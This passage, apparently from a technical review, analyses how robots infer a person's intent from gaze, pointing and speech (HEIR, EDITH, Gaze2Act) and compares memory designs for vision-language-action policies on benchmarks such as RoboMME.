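| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.85 | 78.43 | 81.25 | 68.92 | 69.19 | 76.76 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 74.97 | 75.25 | 79.13 | 48.38 | 45.41 | 58.38 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.99 | 67.34 | 71.36 | 29.46 | 28.11 | 33.78 |

True history, taken from human annotations, raised Slot F1 by more than four points in every model. History built from a model's own answers, the only kind a working robot would have, raised it by 0.3 to 1.6 points and made two models' plans slightly worse. Some of the benefit of true history may have little to do with memory, because the annotations also show a model how annotators describe colours and textures and when they list straightening the torso as a separate step. Muse-Glimmer and InternVL3.5 often got that step wrong.

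A wrong answer could mislead a model for the rest of the session. If the model recorded that the stapler came from the white box instead of the tray, "put it back" would send the robot to the wrong place, and that mistake would enter the history too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such errors limit the value of a model's own answers, but they don't measure the effect. Measuring it would require comparing requests that follow a wrong answer with those that follow a right one, or inserting errors on purpose.

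In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a much simpler task than HEIR's, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected. HEIR's sessions are far shorter, so the effect could be smaller, but the same experiment would be easy to run on them.

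It would still miss how a model's mistake affects later requests. In the recordings, a human operator carried out every earlier request, so the stapler is where it should be even if the model misunderstood the request. A robot acting on its own mistake would have moved the wrong object, and the next request would start from a room the person didn't expect.

### Five requests out of 27

For the live test, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to infer the intent because it was better suited to the speed of live interaction. The smaller planning model chose the steps, a navigation model drove the robot, and a VLA moved its arms and torso. Two people made 27 requests, which ranged from asking the robot to go somewhere to asking it to help tidy a bed sheet. Nobody was allowed to intervene while the robot worked.

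The robot completed five requests, or 18.52%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 37%. Both people had taken part in the HEIR recordings, though in different clothes, and the test used the same room, so the robot would probably do worse in a stranger's home.

The separate parts did much better than this. The robot completed 81.25% of 32 navigation steps, and in a separate test the VLA succeeded in 68.33% of 60 attempts to pick something up and put it down. The low overall rate is less surprising once these numbers are multiplied. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and a single failure ruins the task, then *t* steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues use this formula as a simplified model of long tasks. A typical request to fetch something needs two navigation steps and two manipulation steps. With Gemma's plan score of 0.78, the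 chance of success is

0.78 × 0.8125² × 0.6833² ≈ 0.24

The robot used Qwen, whose plan score with its own history was 0.69, which gives about 0.21.

This calculation is only a rough illustration. It assumes that failures are independent, although a badly parked robot is more likely to miss its grasp. It also mixes different measures. The plan score counts matching sequences of labels, but the robot doesn't follow that plan step by step, so a wrong plan doesn't always make the request fail. The calculation leaves out errors by the planning model, which would lower the result, and second attempts after a failed grasp, which would raise it. Some of the 27 requests also needed fewer steps. The result of 0.21 is therefore close to the measured 0.19 partly by luck.

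The calculation suggests that better manipulation would help more than better planning. A perfect plan would raise the chance of success from 21% to 31%, while raising the success of each manipulation step to 90% would bring it to 37%. Even if the robot always knew what the person wanted, each step would have to work about 97% of the time for all four to succeed nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues blame the low rate largely on accumulating errors, but they don't report how many of the 22 failures began with a wrong intent. They also didn't repeat the live requests without gaze, apart from a few cases such as the doll on the sofa, so they haven't measured how much gaze helps the robot complete requests.

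The system infers the intent once, before the robot moves, and treats it as fixed until the request is finished. After this inference, the planning model gets only the robot's cameras and joint readings. It makes its next decision when the robot has been still for 20 seconds. It can continue, switch to another step or stop, but it cannot ask a question. In the recordings, participants sometimes reached for the object they wanted next, and the operator could respond. The live system cannot revise the inferred intent in response to such a gesture.

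## EDITH: acting on a glance or a pointing finger

Lee and colleagues released EDITH in June 2026. Unlike HEIR's live system, it keeps watching the person after inferring a request. While the robot's arms are moving, a VLM still examines video from the person's glasses and adds new requests to a list. The person can point at a muffin and say "this muffin", or glance at a screwdriver while both hands are full, and the system has to work out which object they mean.

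### From the glasses to the arm

Suppose someone says "Give me this muffin, this muffin, and this muffin" while pointing at three of the six muffins on a table. EDITH handles the request in five steps.

1. The glasses stream video, gaze and sound to a computer, which transcribes the speech and aligns everything with the robot's own readings at 15 frames per second.
2. Every 120 frames, or eight seconds, the software prepares the latest clip for the VLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It crops each frame to a square around the marked gaze point, captions the person's words at the moment they were spoken, and keeps four frames per second.
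3. The VLM outputs a list of subtasks, or nothing if it finds no request. Each subtask pairs a written instruction with a *keyframe*, the frame from the glasses that shows what the person meant. For a muffin, this is a frame in which the person's finger is pointing at it.
4. The software adds the subtasks to the end of a queue.
5. A VLA takes the first subtask and moves the arms, using the instruction, the keyframe and the robot's cameras. It also estimates the probability that the subtask is finished. When this exceeds 0.8, the software removes the subtask and the VLA starts on the next one.

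The VLM and the VLA run in parallel, so a person can ask for something else while the robot is busy. But the clips don't overlap, so a request made at the start of one reaches the VLM almost eight seconds later. Lee and colleagues list this delay as one of EDITH's two main limitations.

With the keyframe, the system doesn't depend entirely on words. A VLM describing a muffin may describe the wrong one or use a phrase that wasn't in the VLA's training data. A frame copied from the video can still be the wrong frame, but it shows only objects that the camera recorded.

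The VLA also has to learn to use the keyframe. Its training instructions name every object in full, so it could learn to follow the words alone. Lee and colleagues prevent this with *modality dropout*, hiding part of the input during training. In some examples they replace the keyframe with a blank image. In others they replace the object's name with "this one", so the instruction becomes "Pick up this one and serve it to the user" and only the keyframe shows which object to take.

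A separate VLA was trained for each of the three tasks, two on 80 demonstrations each and the third on 120. The operator steering the robot didn't know in advance what the person would ask for and had to work it out from their words, gestures and glances.

### How often it works

In the muffin task, the person points at three muffins in turn. In the tumbler task, they point at two tumblers and at the basket where each should go. In the tool task, they are assembling a metal stand and can only glance at a screwdriver or a metal profile while saying something like "Give me that driver". A trial succeeds only if the robot handles all the right objects in the right order.

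Lee and colleagues tested each method in 48 trials per task, with four evaluators making the requests. EDITH succeeded in 48.6% of trials on average, while the language-only baselines stayed below 7%.

The low baseline scores mostly confirm that nobody could solve these tasks from the words alone. A robot that moved perfectly but guessed which objects the person meant would succeed about 6% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Lee and colleagues also made a more demanding comparison, in which they gave the baseline a full description of each object. EDITH averaged 59.7% in that set of results, which involved two evaluators and appears in the last two columns of the table.

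| Task | Possible choices | Success by guessing | Full description in words, no glasses | EDITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffins | 3 of 6, in order | 0.8% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Tumblers | 2 of 5, in order, each into 1 of 2 baskets | 1.3% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Tools | 1 of 2 screwdrivers, 1 of 3 metal profiles | 16.7% | 56.3% | 83.3% |

EDITH's advantage was largest for the muffins, which differ only in their small toppings. For the tumblers, which are easy to describe by colour and position, the difference was a single trial. Pointing therefore seems to help the robot most when the object is hard to describe. It also saves the person some effort. In a study, 16 participants rated the mental effort of asking for muffins at an average of 5.2 out of 7 with words alone and 2.4 with EDITH. Part of this difference may reflect frustration, since the robot failed more often with words alone and participants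 gave their ratings right after the trials.

As with HEIR's multi-step requests, errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, a robot that gets all three muffins right half the time gets each one right about 79% of the time.

The user's height also matters. The two people who recorded the training data were 167 and 173 cm tall. When Lee and colleagues tested EDITH with five people who were shorter or taller, the success rate fell by half in the muffin task and by 27% in the tool task, which involves no pointing. A tall person reaches over the muffins from above, while a shorter one reaches towards the front of the display, so the keyframes look different. Differences in height might explain part of the gap between the results with four evaluators and those with two, but so might chance.

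Another test comes closer to unstated intent because the robot received no instruction. A person packed green or pink tumblers into boxes and put the boxes on a shelf, and the robot had to sort the boxes by content. It had to keep track of which tumbler went into which box and where the person put that box. EDITH succeeded 53.4% of the time.

### A pointing finger seen from the side

Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing or replacing them one at a time. Removing the keyframe lowered success in the muffin task by 41.7 points, as did giving the VLM the robot's view instead of the video from the glasses.

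The first result fits the problems with wording described above. The second is more surprising, because the robot's cameras could see the person pointing, and the VLM still found the right moments in the video. But the frames it picked didn't show which muffin the person meant, because of *parallax*, the change in how objects line up when the viewpoint moves. In the glasses video, the fingertip and the muffin lie on the same line of sight, so they appear together. In the robot's video, there is a gap between them, and several muffins may be plausible targets.

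People have the same difficulty. Herbort, Krause and Kunde (2020), in *Perspective determines the production and interpretation of pointing gestures*, put 24 participants in a virtual room where they either pointed at a disk on a screen or judged where a virtual person was pointing. They did both from the pointer's own viewpoint and from 3.5 metres to the side. The viewpoint had a much larger effect than the task. From the pointer's viewpoint, both their pointing and their judgments matched a line from the eye through the fingertip to the target. From the side, participants tended to extend the line of the arm instead, which leads observers to judge that a person is pointing higher than they intend.

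An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be on a table. Suppose a person's eyes are 60 cm above the tabletop, their shoulder is 35 cm above it, and their fingertip is 20 cm above it and 40 cm in front of them. The line from the eyes through the fingertip meets the table 60 cm away, at the muffin, while the line from the shoulder through the fingertip meets it 93 cm away. A robot that followed the line from the shoulder would look 33 cm behind the muffin, probably in another row or past the display.

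A robot could avoid this error by locating the person's eyes and calculating the right line. Copying how human observers read the gesture would not work, and their judgments don't follow a simple rule. According to *Perception of pointing gestures in 3D space* (2024), observers who see a pointer from the side on a flat screen don't continue the line of the arm straight, and their answers are biased towards the pointer's shoulder height. With the glasses, the robot doesn't need to calculate the line because the camera sits close to the person's eyes, but the VLA still has to match the keyframe to its own camera images.

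### Eyes that run ahead of the words

Gaze poses a different problem because people usually look at an object before they name it. In *Look together* (2015), a study of people instructing a partner, the instructors named an object 1.31 seconds on average after first looking at it. Earlier studies found a delay of about 0.8 to 1 second. According to *Semantic processing during continuous speech production* (2023), people naming several objects usually look at the first for about 0.5 to 0.7 seconds before moving on to the second.

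So people have often looked away from an object by the time they name it. If someone looks at muffin A for 0.6 seconds, then at muffin B, and starts saying "this muffin" 0.9 seconds after first looking at A, they are looking at B while asking for A.

This is a problem for any rule that looks up where the person was looking during a particular word. Lai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FAM-HRI*, use such a rule in a system that combines speech and gaze from the same kind of glasses. A language model picks out the word during which the person is most likely to be looking at the target. The software then compares each candidate object's position *p* with the gaze points *g* recorded during that word and chooses the object with the smallest weighted distance:

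Σₙ exp(α(n − N)) · ‖gₙ − p‖

Here *n* numbers the gaze points from 0 to *N*, and a positive α gives later points more weight. With the published settings, a word that lasts 0.3 seconds yields six gaze points, and the last two carry about two thirds of the weight. This weighting helps if the eyes are still settling on the target, but it increases the error if they are already moving on to the next object.

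The rule worked well in the tests Lai and colleagues designed for it. Their 32 participants picked out one of nine similar pawns with 96% success, and succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in three sets of tasks with cups, fruit and plates. But the pawns stood 15 cm apart and participants selected one at a time, so they had less reason to look ahead to the next object. The robot also chose from a fixed set of movements, such as picking up and placing, so these results aren't directly comparable with EDITH's.

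Lee and colleagues used a version of this system as a baseline. It succeeded in 22.9% of muffin trials, and in 12.5% when the evaluators also checked messages on their phone between requests. If both figures come from 48 trials, the difference is 11 successes versus 6, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between this baseline and EDITH in the trials without phone checks is better evidence that a fixed rule handles quick requests poorly.

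EDITH seemed to cope well with the phone. In the results with two evaluators, the share of steps it completed fell by only 0.5% in relative terms, compared with 17.8% for another baseline, a VLA that received the live picture from the glasses directly. That baseline also did better when people stared at the object until the robot took it than in the tool task, where they glanced at it and went back to work. A VLM that examines eight seconds of video at once can find the moment of the request even if the person has since looked away.

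At four frames per second, though, a glance of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds fills only two or three frames, which gives the VLM little evidence. The VLM is instructed to look for a moment when words, gesture and gaze agree, but when requests come in quick succession, the gaze may never coincide with the other cues. Pointing then provides a second clue, but the tool task has no pointing.

### Wrong intent or wrong movement

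EDITH can fail because the VLM misunderstands the person or because the VLA doesn't carry out the subtask. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues had a human replace the VLM and give the VLA the correct instructions and keyframes. Any improvement over the normal system shows how often the VLM misread the person's intent, while the remaining failures are attributed to the VLA's movements.

With two evaluators, errors of intent were more common than errors of movement in the muffin task, where people pointed quickly at objects packed close together, but less common in the other two tasks. With four evaluators, errors of intent were more common on average. The balance therefore depends on the task and perhaps on the people, and improving only one of the two networks would leave many failures.

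The labels also make the line between them look clearer than it is. The VLA has to work out from the keyframe which object to take, so picking the wrong muffin from a correct keyframe counts as a movement error. The trouble with taller people is of this kind. Lee and colleagues attribute it to the VLA, which often fails on keyframes of gestures unlike those in its training data.

### Requests the person cannot take back

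In the published algorithm, the VLM can only add subtasks to the queue, and the software removes a subtask only when the VLA's completion estimate exceeds 0.8. If someone asks for three muffins and then says "forget about the last one" while the robot is fetching the first, the algorithm has no step for cancelling the third. This conclusion comes from reading the algorithm, not from a test.

The published instructions to the VLM also suggest this. They list "not that one" and "forget about that" among the remarks the VLM should detect, but they allow only two responses: adding something to the queue or doing nothing. The VLM is supposed to do nothing only when the person in the clip is silent and passive. If the person cancelled a muffin, a VLM that followed these instructions exactly would have to add a subtask. A VLM might break the rule and do nothing, but the robot would still serve the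 muffin.

The algorithm also has no step for asking the person a question when the VLM is unsure, although doing so might settle which of two neighbouring muffins they meant. The VLM has to choose one or leave the request out. The 0.8 threshold doesn't help, because it applies to whether a subtask is finished, not whether it was the right one. Lee and colleagues trained the completion estimate on the moments when the gripper closed on an object or released it, so a robot that puts the wrong muffin on the plate could still count the subtask as complete and move on.

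EDITH thus assumes that the person's intent for each subtask stays fixed from the moment the subtask enters the queue until the robot finishes it. This is harmless for a task that takes a few seconds, such as serving a muffin, but riskier for the last item in a long queue, because the person may no longer want it by the time the robot gets to it.

Adding a command to delete subtasks would be easy. Stopping a movement halfway and putting the object back may be harder, because the VLA would need to learn this, probably from demonstrations in which people change their minds.

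### Whose gaze the robot uses

Two other systems from 2026 have similar names but use gaze in quite different ways. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the live gaze of the person giving the instructions, but only when that person says a keyword. The software finds the object they are looking at, matches it to an object in the robot's view, and tracks it until the next keyword, so the person can look elsewhere in the meantime. Having to look at the target while saying the keyword is less natural than a passing glance, but it avoids most of the timing problem. Training requires no eye tracker, because annotators mark the target points on the recorded videos afterwards.

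Gaze2Act succeeded in 83.5% of trials across 15 tasks on a humanoid robot. The best baseline, which received a specific description in words, reached 41.5%. These tasks involved at most one object and one destination, so the score doesn't show that the method is better than EDITH's.

A new keyword replaces the old target, unlike in EDITH's queue. Zuo and colleagues tested this by having the person switch to a different object after the robot had started moving. The robot handed over the new object in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for two baselines that received the change in words. It failed in more than half the trials despite a clear signal that the person wanted something else, so at least part of the difficulty was redirecting a movement that had already begun.

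In *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a network on videos of people handling objects, many of which include eye-tracking data. The robot then uses its own camera image and the instruction to predict where a person doing the task would look, and guides its arms using that point. It does not use a partner's gaze while it works. In a fruit-collecting task, it succeeded 65% of the time with predicted gaze and 40% without a gaze point.

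Real human gaze, recorded from the robot's viewpoint, also gave 65%. An eye tracker therefore did not improve the result in this task, where the robot had to put all the fruit on a plate and nobody had a particular piece in mind. GazeVLA uses "intention" to mean the next place to look in a task the robot already knows. This could help a robot grasp a muffin, but it doesn't show which muffin the person across the table wants.

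## Stored memories or a recurrent state: two studies compared

A robot that works with someone for half an hour has to remember more than the last request. "Put it back" may refer to something the robot moved ten minutes ago, and if the third and fourth bolts look the same, it has to keep count to tell them apart. EDITH stores a request as a single frame. HEIR's models could use a written list of earlier requests, though a list built from their own answers helped very little.

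In theory, a belief would be enough, because it contains everything from the past that is relevant now. But nobody can write down all the goals and observations that might occur in a real kitchen, let alone their probabilities. Learned systems therefore approximate a belief. Some compress the past as it happens, while others store it and fetch the relevant part later.

### Compressing the past or storing it

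A *recurrent state* is a fixed-size summary of the past that a learned network rewrites at every step. If *m* is the state and *o* the newest observation, then

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A Bayesian filter has the same form, so a recurrent state could in principle hold a belief, but its contents depend on training, and nobody labels the numbers in it. The main advantage of a recurrent state is that an update takes the same amount of computation after half an hour as after one second. It can also add up weak evidence over many steps, as the filter did with the kettle and the tea drawer.

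The drawback is that the network has to discard detail before anyone knows which details will matter. If nobody has mentioned the stapler yet, the network may not keep its position in the tray. *Retrieval memory* avoids this by storing past observations, or *embeddings* of them (lists of numbers with which a network represents an image or a text), and fetching the entries that seem relevant now. A stored frame of the tray still shows where the stapler was. But the store keeps growing, and the system has to find the few frames that matter in it. Glasses that stream 15 frames per second produce 27,000 frames in half an hour. Networks process images and text in small units called *tokens*, and even at 16 tokens per frame, half an hour comes to 432,000 tokens.

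Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, work out what an ideal memory should keep, whether it compresses or stores. They start from the equation

I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m)

where *h* is the whole history, *m* the memory, *o* the current observation and *a* the action a human demonstrator would take. I(a; h | o) is the amount of information about the right action that the history adds to the current observation. The equation splits this into the part that the memory keeps and the part that it loses. The total depends only on the task, so the best memory is the one that keeps the most.

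Suppose a person has opened either the tea drawer or the coffee drawer, each with a probability of 0.5. Both drawers are now shut, and the robot should fetch the matching tin. The history provides one bit of information about the right action that is missing from the current image. A memory that records which drawer the person opened keeps that bit, but one that stores the frames in which the image changed most might lose it, for instance if switching on a light changed the image more than opening the drawer did.

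By this standard, a memory can be much simpler than a belief, which also has to predict future observations. When Yu and colleagues also trained their memory to predict the future, its performance did not improve.

### A belief made of similar memories

Nayak, Shaik and Wang (2026), in *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning*, chose retrieval. Their system, published in April 2026, answers multiple-choice questions about egocentric kitchen video. It is built around a small VLM with roughly two billion parameters. Before the VLM answers, the software

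1. turns the current clip and text into an embedding *z*;
2. compares *z* with the embeddings *zₖ* of past situations in its store and picks the *K* most similar;
3. averages the content *cₖ* stored with those entries, giving more weight to closer matches;
4. passes the average to the VLM together with *z*.

The researchers call this average a belief:

b = Σₖ wₖ cₖ, with wₖ = exp(sim(z, zₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ))

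Suppose the software retrieves three memories with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The exponentials are 2.46, 2.23 and 1.65, so the weights are about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The third memory is a much poorer match than the first but still gets two thirds as much weight. This is because the suggested similarity measure, the cosine, only ranges from −1 to 1, and the exponentials of such small numbers don't differ much. The published formula doesn't scale the similarities, but multiplying them by ten beforehand would change the weights to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

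The weights show how much each of the three memories contributes to the average. They add up to one, but they are not a probability distribution over intents, and no entry in the resulting list of numbers, *b*, stands for tea or coffee. Labelling each memory with the goal the person turned out to have would give something closer to a real belief. If the first and third memories came from people making tea and the second from someone making coffee, tea would get 0.39 + 0.26 = 0.65. That number would still depend partly on how many tea clips were in the store and whether the kitchens looked alike.

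The formula also has no term for the previous belief. If the person opened the tea drawer a minute ago and is now standing at the kettle, the search starts from the current clip, and the drawer matters only if the search returns it. A Bayesian filter would carry that evidence forward. Nayak and colleagues chose this design because, they reason, people often decide by recalling similar situations. They also assume that the person's intent stays constant during the interaction.

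Researchers who work on recurrent states use "belief" just as loosely. *S²-VLA* (2026) uses it for the state of a small recurrent network that learns only from errors in the robot's predicted movements, with no labels for the stage of the task. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses it for a compact state that tracks task progress. Either state may be useful, but neither gives the robot a probability, such as 0.875, that it could use to decide whether to fetch the tea.

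### What the kitchen questions measure

Nayak and colleagues tested their system on HD-EPIC, a set of detailed first-person kitchen recordings. They trained the VLM on it with and without retrieval. The table shows the results in percent, alongside those of the best other model they list.

| Questions about | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gemini Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 49.5 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 96.7 |
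| Ingredients | 51.7 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 |
| Nutrition | 53.2 | 56.8 | 34.7 | 85.0 |
| Actions | 40.5 | 43.0 | 39.6 | 92.5 |
| 3D layout | 40.2 | 42.1 | 32.5 | 93.8 |
| Object motion | 38.6 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 92.7 |
| Gaze | 43.5 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 75.0 |
| Published average | 44.6 | 48.8 | 37.6 | 90.3 |

Retrieval reportedly raised the average score by 4.2 points, but the seven scores without retrieval average 45.3, which would make the gain 3.5. Retrieval helped most with questions about ingredients and not at all with questions about gaze, the category closest to what the person is attending to. Many of the questions, such as those about nutrition, have little to do with intent, and the test involves no robot.

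Nayak and colleagues' VLM had most of its lead over Gemini Pro, seven points, before retrieval was added. It had been trained on HD-EPIC, while Gemini Pro answered without such training. The other models compared, such as Llama 3.2 and LongVA, are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores don't show whether a current VLM would benefit from this kind of memory.

It is also unclear why retrieval helped. The store contains the system's answer in each past situation and whether it was right. If the VLM receives some of this, it may be learning what correct answers to similar questions look like rather than anything about the person. Replacing the retrieved memories with random ones would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include it.

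### Memory types on one robot

The second study tests memory in a system that has to act. Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, published in March 2026, added different types of memory to the same VLA, π0.5, and trained it on 1,600 demonstrations of 16 tasks. A simulated robot arm performs them at a table, and each requires information that is no longer visible. There are four tasks of each type:

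- counting, such as pressing a button exactly when a moving cube reaches a target for the fourth time;
- hidden objects, such as lifting the container that covers the green cube after the containers have swapped places;
- earlier references, such as picking up every cube that lit up briefly;
- copying movements, such as following the route around some sticks that a video showed.

The recurrent versions compress past images into a fixed-size state. In the language versions, a VLM uses the current image and its own earlier instructions to write the next instruction, such as "pick up the green cube at [63, 152]". The perceptual versions keep tokens from past images. The simplest of these takes frames at even intervals. The part of the VLA that generates movements can give more weight to some of these frames than to others, but this version doesn't search for relevant frames as Nayak and colleagues'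 system does.

The table shows the best version of each type, with success rates in percent. Each score averages nine runs of 800 episodes.

| Memory | Counting | Hidden objects | Earlier references | Copying movements | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.93 |
| Recurrent state | 36.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 10.8 | 22.35 |
| Language | 38.0 | 39.3 | 31.6 | 21.9 | 32.70 |
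| Sampled frames | 65.2 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 44.51 |
| Correct instructions from the simulator | 83.9 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 64.0 | 84.08 |

The last row shows that the VLA could carry out most tasks when it received the right instruction at each step. The low scores in the other rows are therefore mostly due to missing or misused information rather than clumsy movements. (An exception is inserting a peg into a box, which succeeded only 16% of the time even with correct instructions.)

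No type of memory was best at every task. Language did better than frames with hidden objects, largely because of one task in which the containers never move, so the VLM's note of where the green cube is stays correct. When the containers swapped places during a video, success with language fell from 89% to 31%. Frames were far better for copying a movement, which is hard to describe in words. Dai and colleagues found similar results on a real robot. It put away a set number of fruits in 9 of 10 trials with language and 6 of 10 with frames, but succeeded at drawing a pattern in only 2 of 10 with language and 8 of 10 with frames.

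### Why the recurrent versions did badly

Dai and colleagues suspect that the recurrent versions did poorly because adding shallow recurrent layers to a VLA that had never used any made training unstable. The recurrent versions also needed more computer memory, so each training step used 16 examples instead of 64. Since all versions trained for the same number of steps, the recurrent ones saw a quarter as many examples. RoboMME shows that these recurrent versions performed poorly, but it is weak evidence against recurrent states in general.

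Later work supports this reading. *μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory tokens to a different VLA, carries them from one step to the next, and changes almost nothing else. Average success on five simulated tasks it was trained on rose from 42% to 84%. The size of the gain depended on how many steps the training signal covered. Success was 84% when errors in the robot's movements could correct the memory from two steps, the current one and the one before. It was only 57% with one step or eight, so testing just those two settings would have made recurrent memory look much less useful.

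The same study also tested a version that, instead of a recurrent state, received a stored observation at every step: the first frame of the episode. It scored 85% on the same tasks, about the same as the best recurrent version. In several of these tasks, such as remembering a colour, the first frame shows everything the robot needs. A system may not need to learn compression if it is clear in advance which frame to keep, but this is rarely clear when a robot works with a person.

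Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *T²Mem*, went back to π0.5 and RoboMME with a more elaborate recurrent memory. It is a small network whose weights *W* change while the robot works. From each new observation, the system computes a key *k* and a value *v*. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network's output for *k* is closer to *v*:

W ← W − η ∇ ½‖f_W(k) − v‖²

Here *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The system reads the memory by feeding in a query computed from the current observation. The number of weights never grows, so the memory is still a recurrent state. Dai and colleagues' versions of the idea reached about 22%. Liu and colleagues reached 56.83%, well above the result for sampled frames on the same VLA.

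They credit part of this to alternating the training. The VLA first learns the tasks without memory. Then the memory and the VLA take turns learning, starting with the memory, while the other stays fixed. If both learn at once, each has to adjust to changes in the other. Since the design differs from Dai and colleagues' versions in other ways too, the overall score doesn't show how much the alternation contributed.

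Recurrence still slows training, because each state depends on the one before and a computer can't process all the steps of an episode in parallel. Yu and colleagues needed ten days to train one recurrent design, compared with about 20 hours for their own selection method on the same hardware.

### Counting needs a state, and details need a frame

Yu and colleagues compared the memory types on π0.5 again, limiting each to 64 tokens. That is enough for only four sampled frames, and success with them fell to 27.9%. Two methods that compress the history did slightly better, at 28.5% and 32.2%. With 512 tokens, sampled frames were ahead again, at 44.5% compared with 36.1% for the better of the two compression methods. Whether storing frames works better than compressing the history therefore depends partly on the token budget.

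Which approach works better also depends on what the robot has to remember. Yu and colleagues distinguish facts that a single past frame can show from facts about an ongoing process, such as a count or elapsed time. Their method stores small patches of past images and learns which ones to keep. With 64 tokens, it reached 47.5% on tasks that involve following a demonstrated motion, while the better of the compressing methods reached 24.8%. In the task with the moving cube and the button, the compressing method did better, with 39.3% to 31.3%. It can update a count whenever something happens, whereas a system that stores images has to reconstruct the count from them.

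*Memory Without Curation* (2026) reports a similar difference on another benchmark, RMBench. When a task required remembering one event, a recurrent memory scored 81.0% and a memory of stored keyframes scored 79.0%. When it required remembering several events, the gap widened, with scores of 62.5% and 54.0%. On a button-press counting task, the recurrent memory succeeded 31% of the time, and none of the other methods tested exceeded 3%.

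*Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) combines stored memories with a recurrent state. A recurrent network compresses the whole history into a single token, which it learns to do partly by predicting how far the task has progressed. A separate retriever scores every past frame against the instruction and keeps those above a threshold, so the number of frames varies. The vision-language-action policy uses both the token and the retrieved frames.

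This design reached 49.22% on RoboMME, compared with 44.51% for sampled frames, and improved results on 14 of the 16 tasks. The researchers also tested each part separately on the tasks it was meant to help. The recurrent token raised success on counting tasks by 6.9 points, and replacing evenly spaced frames with retrieved ones raised success on tasks with hidden objects by 4.2 points. However, the complete system did slightly worse on both groups of tasks than the version with only the relevant part.

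On a real robot, the gains were larger but uneven. With the combined memory, the robot succeeded in 24 of 30 trials at picking something up three times and in 28 of 30 at swinging an object back and forth twice, compared with 8 and 11 with sampled frames. But in a shell game with three swaps, it found the right cup in 12 trials with the combined memory and 16 with sampled frames, a difference that could be due to chance.

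The shell game shows that finding the right frames may not be enough. On RoboMME, the retriever's top-scoring frame was relevant 97% of the time, but the complete system succeeded in only 28% of the tasks with hidden objects. A frame showing the cube disappearing under the left cup doesn't help unless the system also tracks the cup as it moves. EDITH faced much the same problem when a person packed tumblers into boxes and moved the boxes to a shelf.

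### Giving a strong model the whole history

Systems that store a lot and leave the interpretation to a powerful model have since scored much higher. In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) sent stored frames and a written progress record to GPT-6 Astra, a large model from OpenAI. It chose the next subtask, π0.5 carried it out, and a small VLM checked after every action chunk whether the subtask was finished. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) kept the whole episode in GPT-6 Astra's input and had it choose every position of the robot's hand, without any training on RoboMME.

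Smaller models have improved too. *EvoMem-VLA* (Na, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) stores selected frames with tokens that encode what changed between two moments. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which keeps the history as video, ranks first among 21 methods on all 16 tasks.

| Source | Memory | What controls the arm | Success on RoboMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Sampled frames | π0.5 | 44.51% |
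| Wang and colleagues | Recurrent token and retrieved frames | π0.5 | 49.22% |
| Yu and colleagues | Selected image patches | π0.5 | 50.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | Recurrent, in changing weights | π0.5 | 56.83% |
| Chen and colleagues | Stored frames and written record, read by GPT-6 Astra | π0.5 | 79.13% |
| Na and colleagues | Selected frames and changes between frames | VLA built on Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% |
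| Jedlicki and colleagues | Whole episode, read by GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra and a motion planner | 92.1% |

The last result exceeds the 90.5% that people achieved in Dai and colleagues' study, where a planner carried out their choices. The rows differ in much more than memory, so the table doesn't rank memory types. It does show that a stored history can contain enough information for nearly all of these tasks, provided the model can use it. In another version of Jedlicki and colleagues' test, more closely spaced frames and a corrected prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 77.8% to 92.3%. The same changes raised the score of GPT-4o, a much older model, by only one point.

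Speed is the obvious obstacle. Each call to GPT-6 Astra took 18.3 seconds on average, and an episode needed between nine and ten calls, so the waiting added up to almost three minutes for a task that takes about 24 seconds in a typical demonstration. The simulator paused during each call, but a person who has asked for a screwdriver will keep moving. When Chen and colleagues tried their system without pausing, π0.5 used up its allowed steps in most episodes before the first answer arrived.

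*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed for a robot that has to keep moving. The memory gives the VLA several seconds of recent video, which shows, for example, how a grasp just slipped. A VLM keeps a short written summary of anything older. If the summary reads "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter" and the robot then picks up a bowl, the VLM rewrites the sentence to include the bowl. With this memory, the robot can clean a kitchen or make a grilled cheese sandwich, tasks that require it to remember events for up to 15 minutes.

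The summary is like a recurrent state written in words, because each version replaces the previous one and loses detail. Torne and colleagues teach the VLM to shorten a list of a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl to "three bowls". This is sensible for tidying up, but the robot then has no record of a blue one if someone asks for it.

### From cubes to a partner's intent

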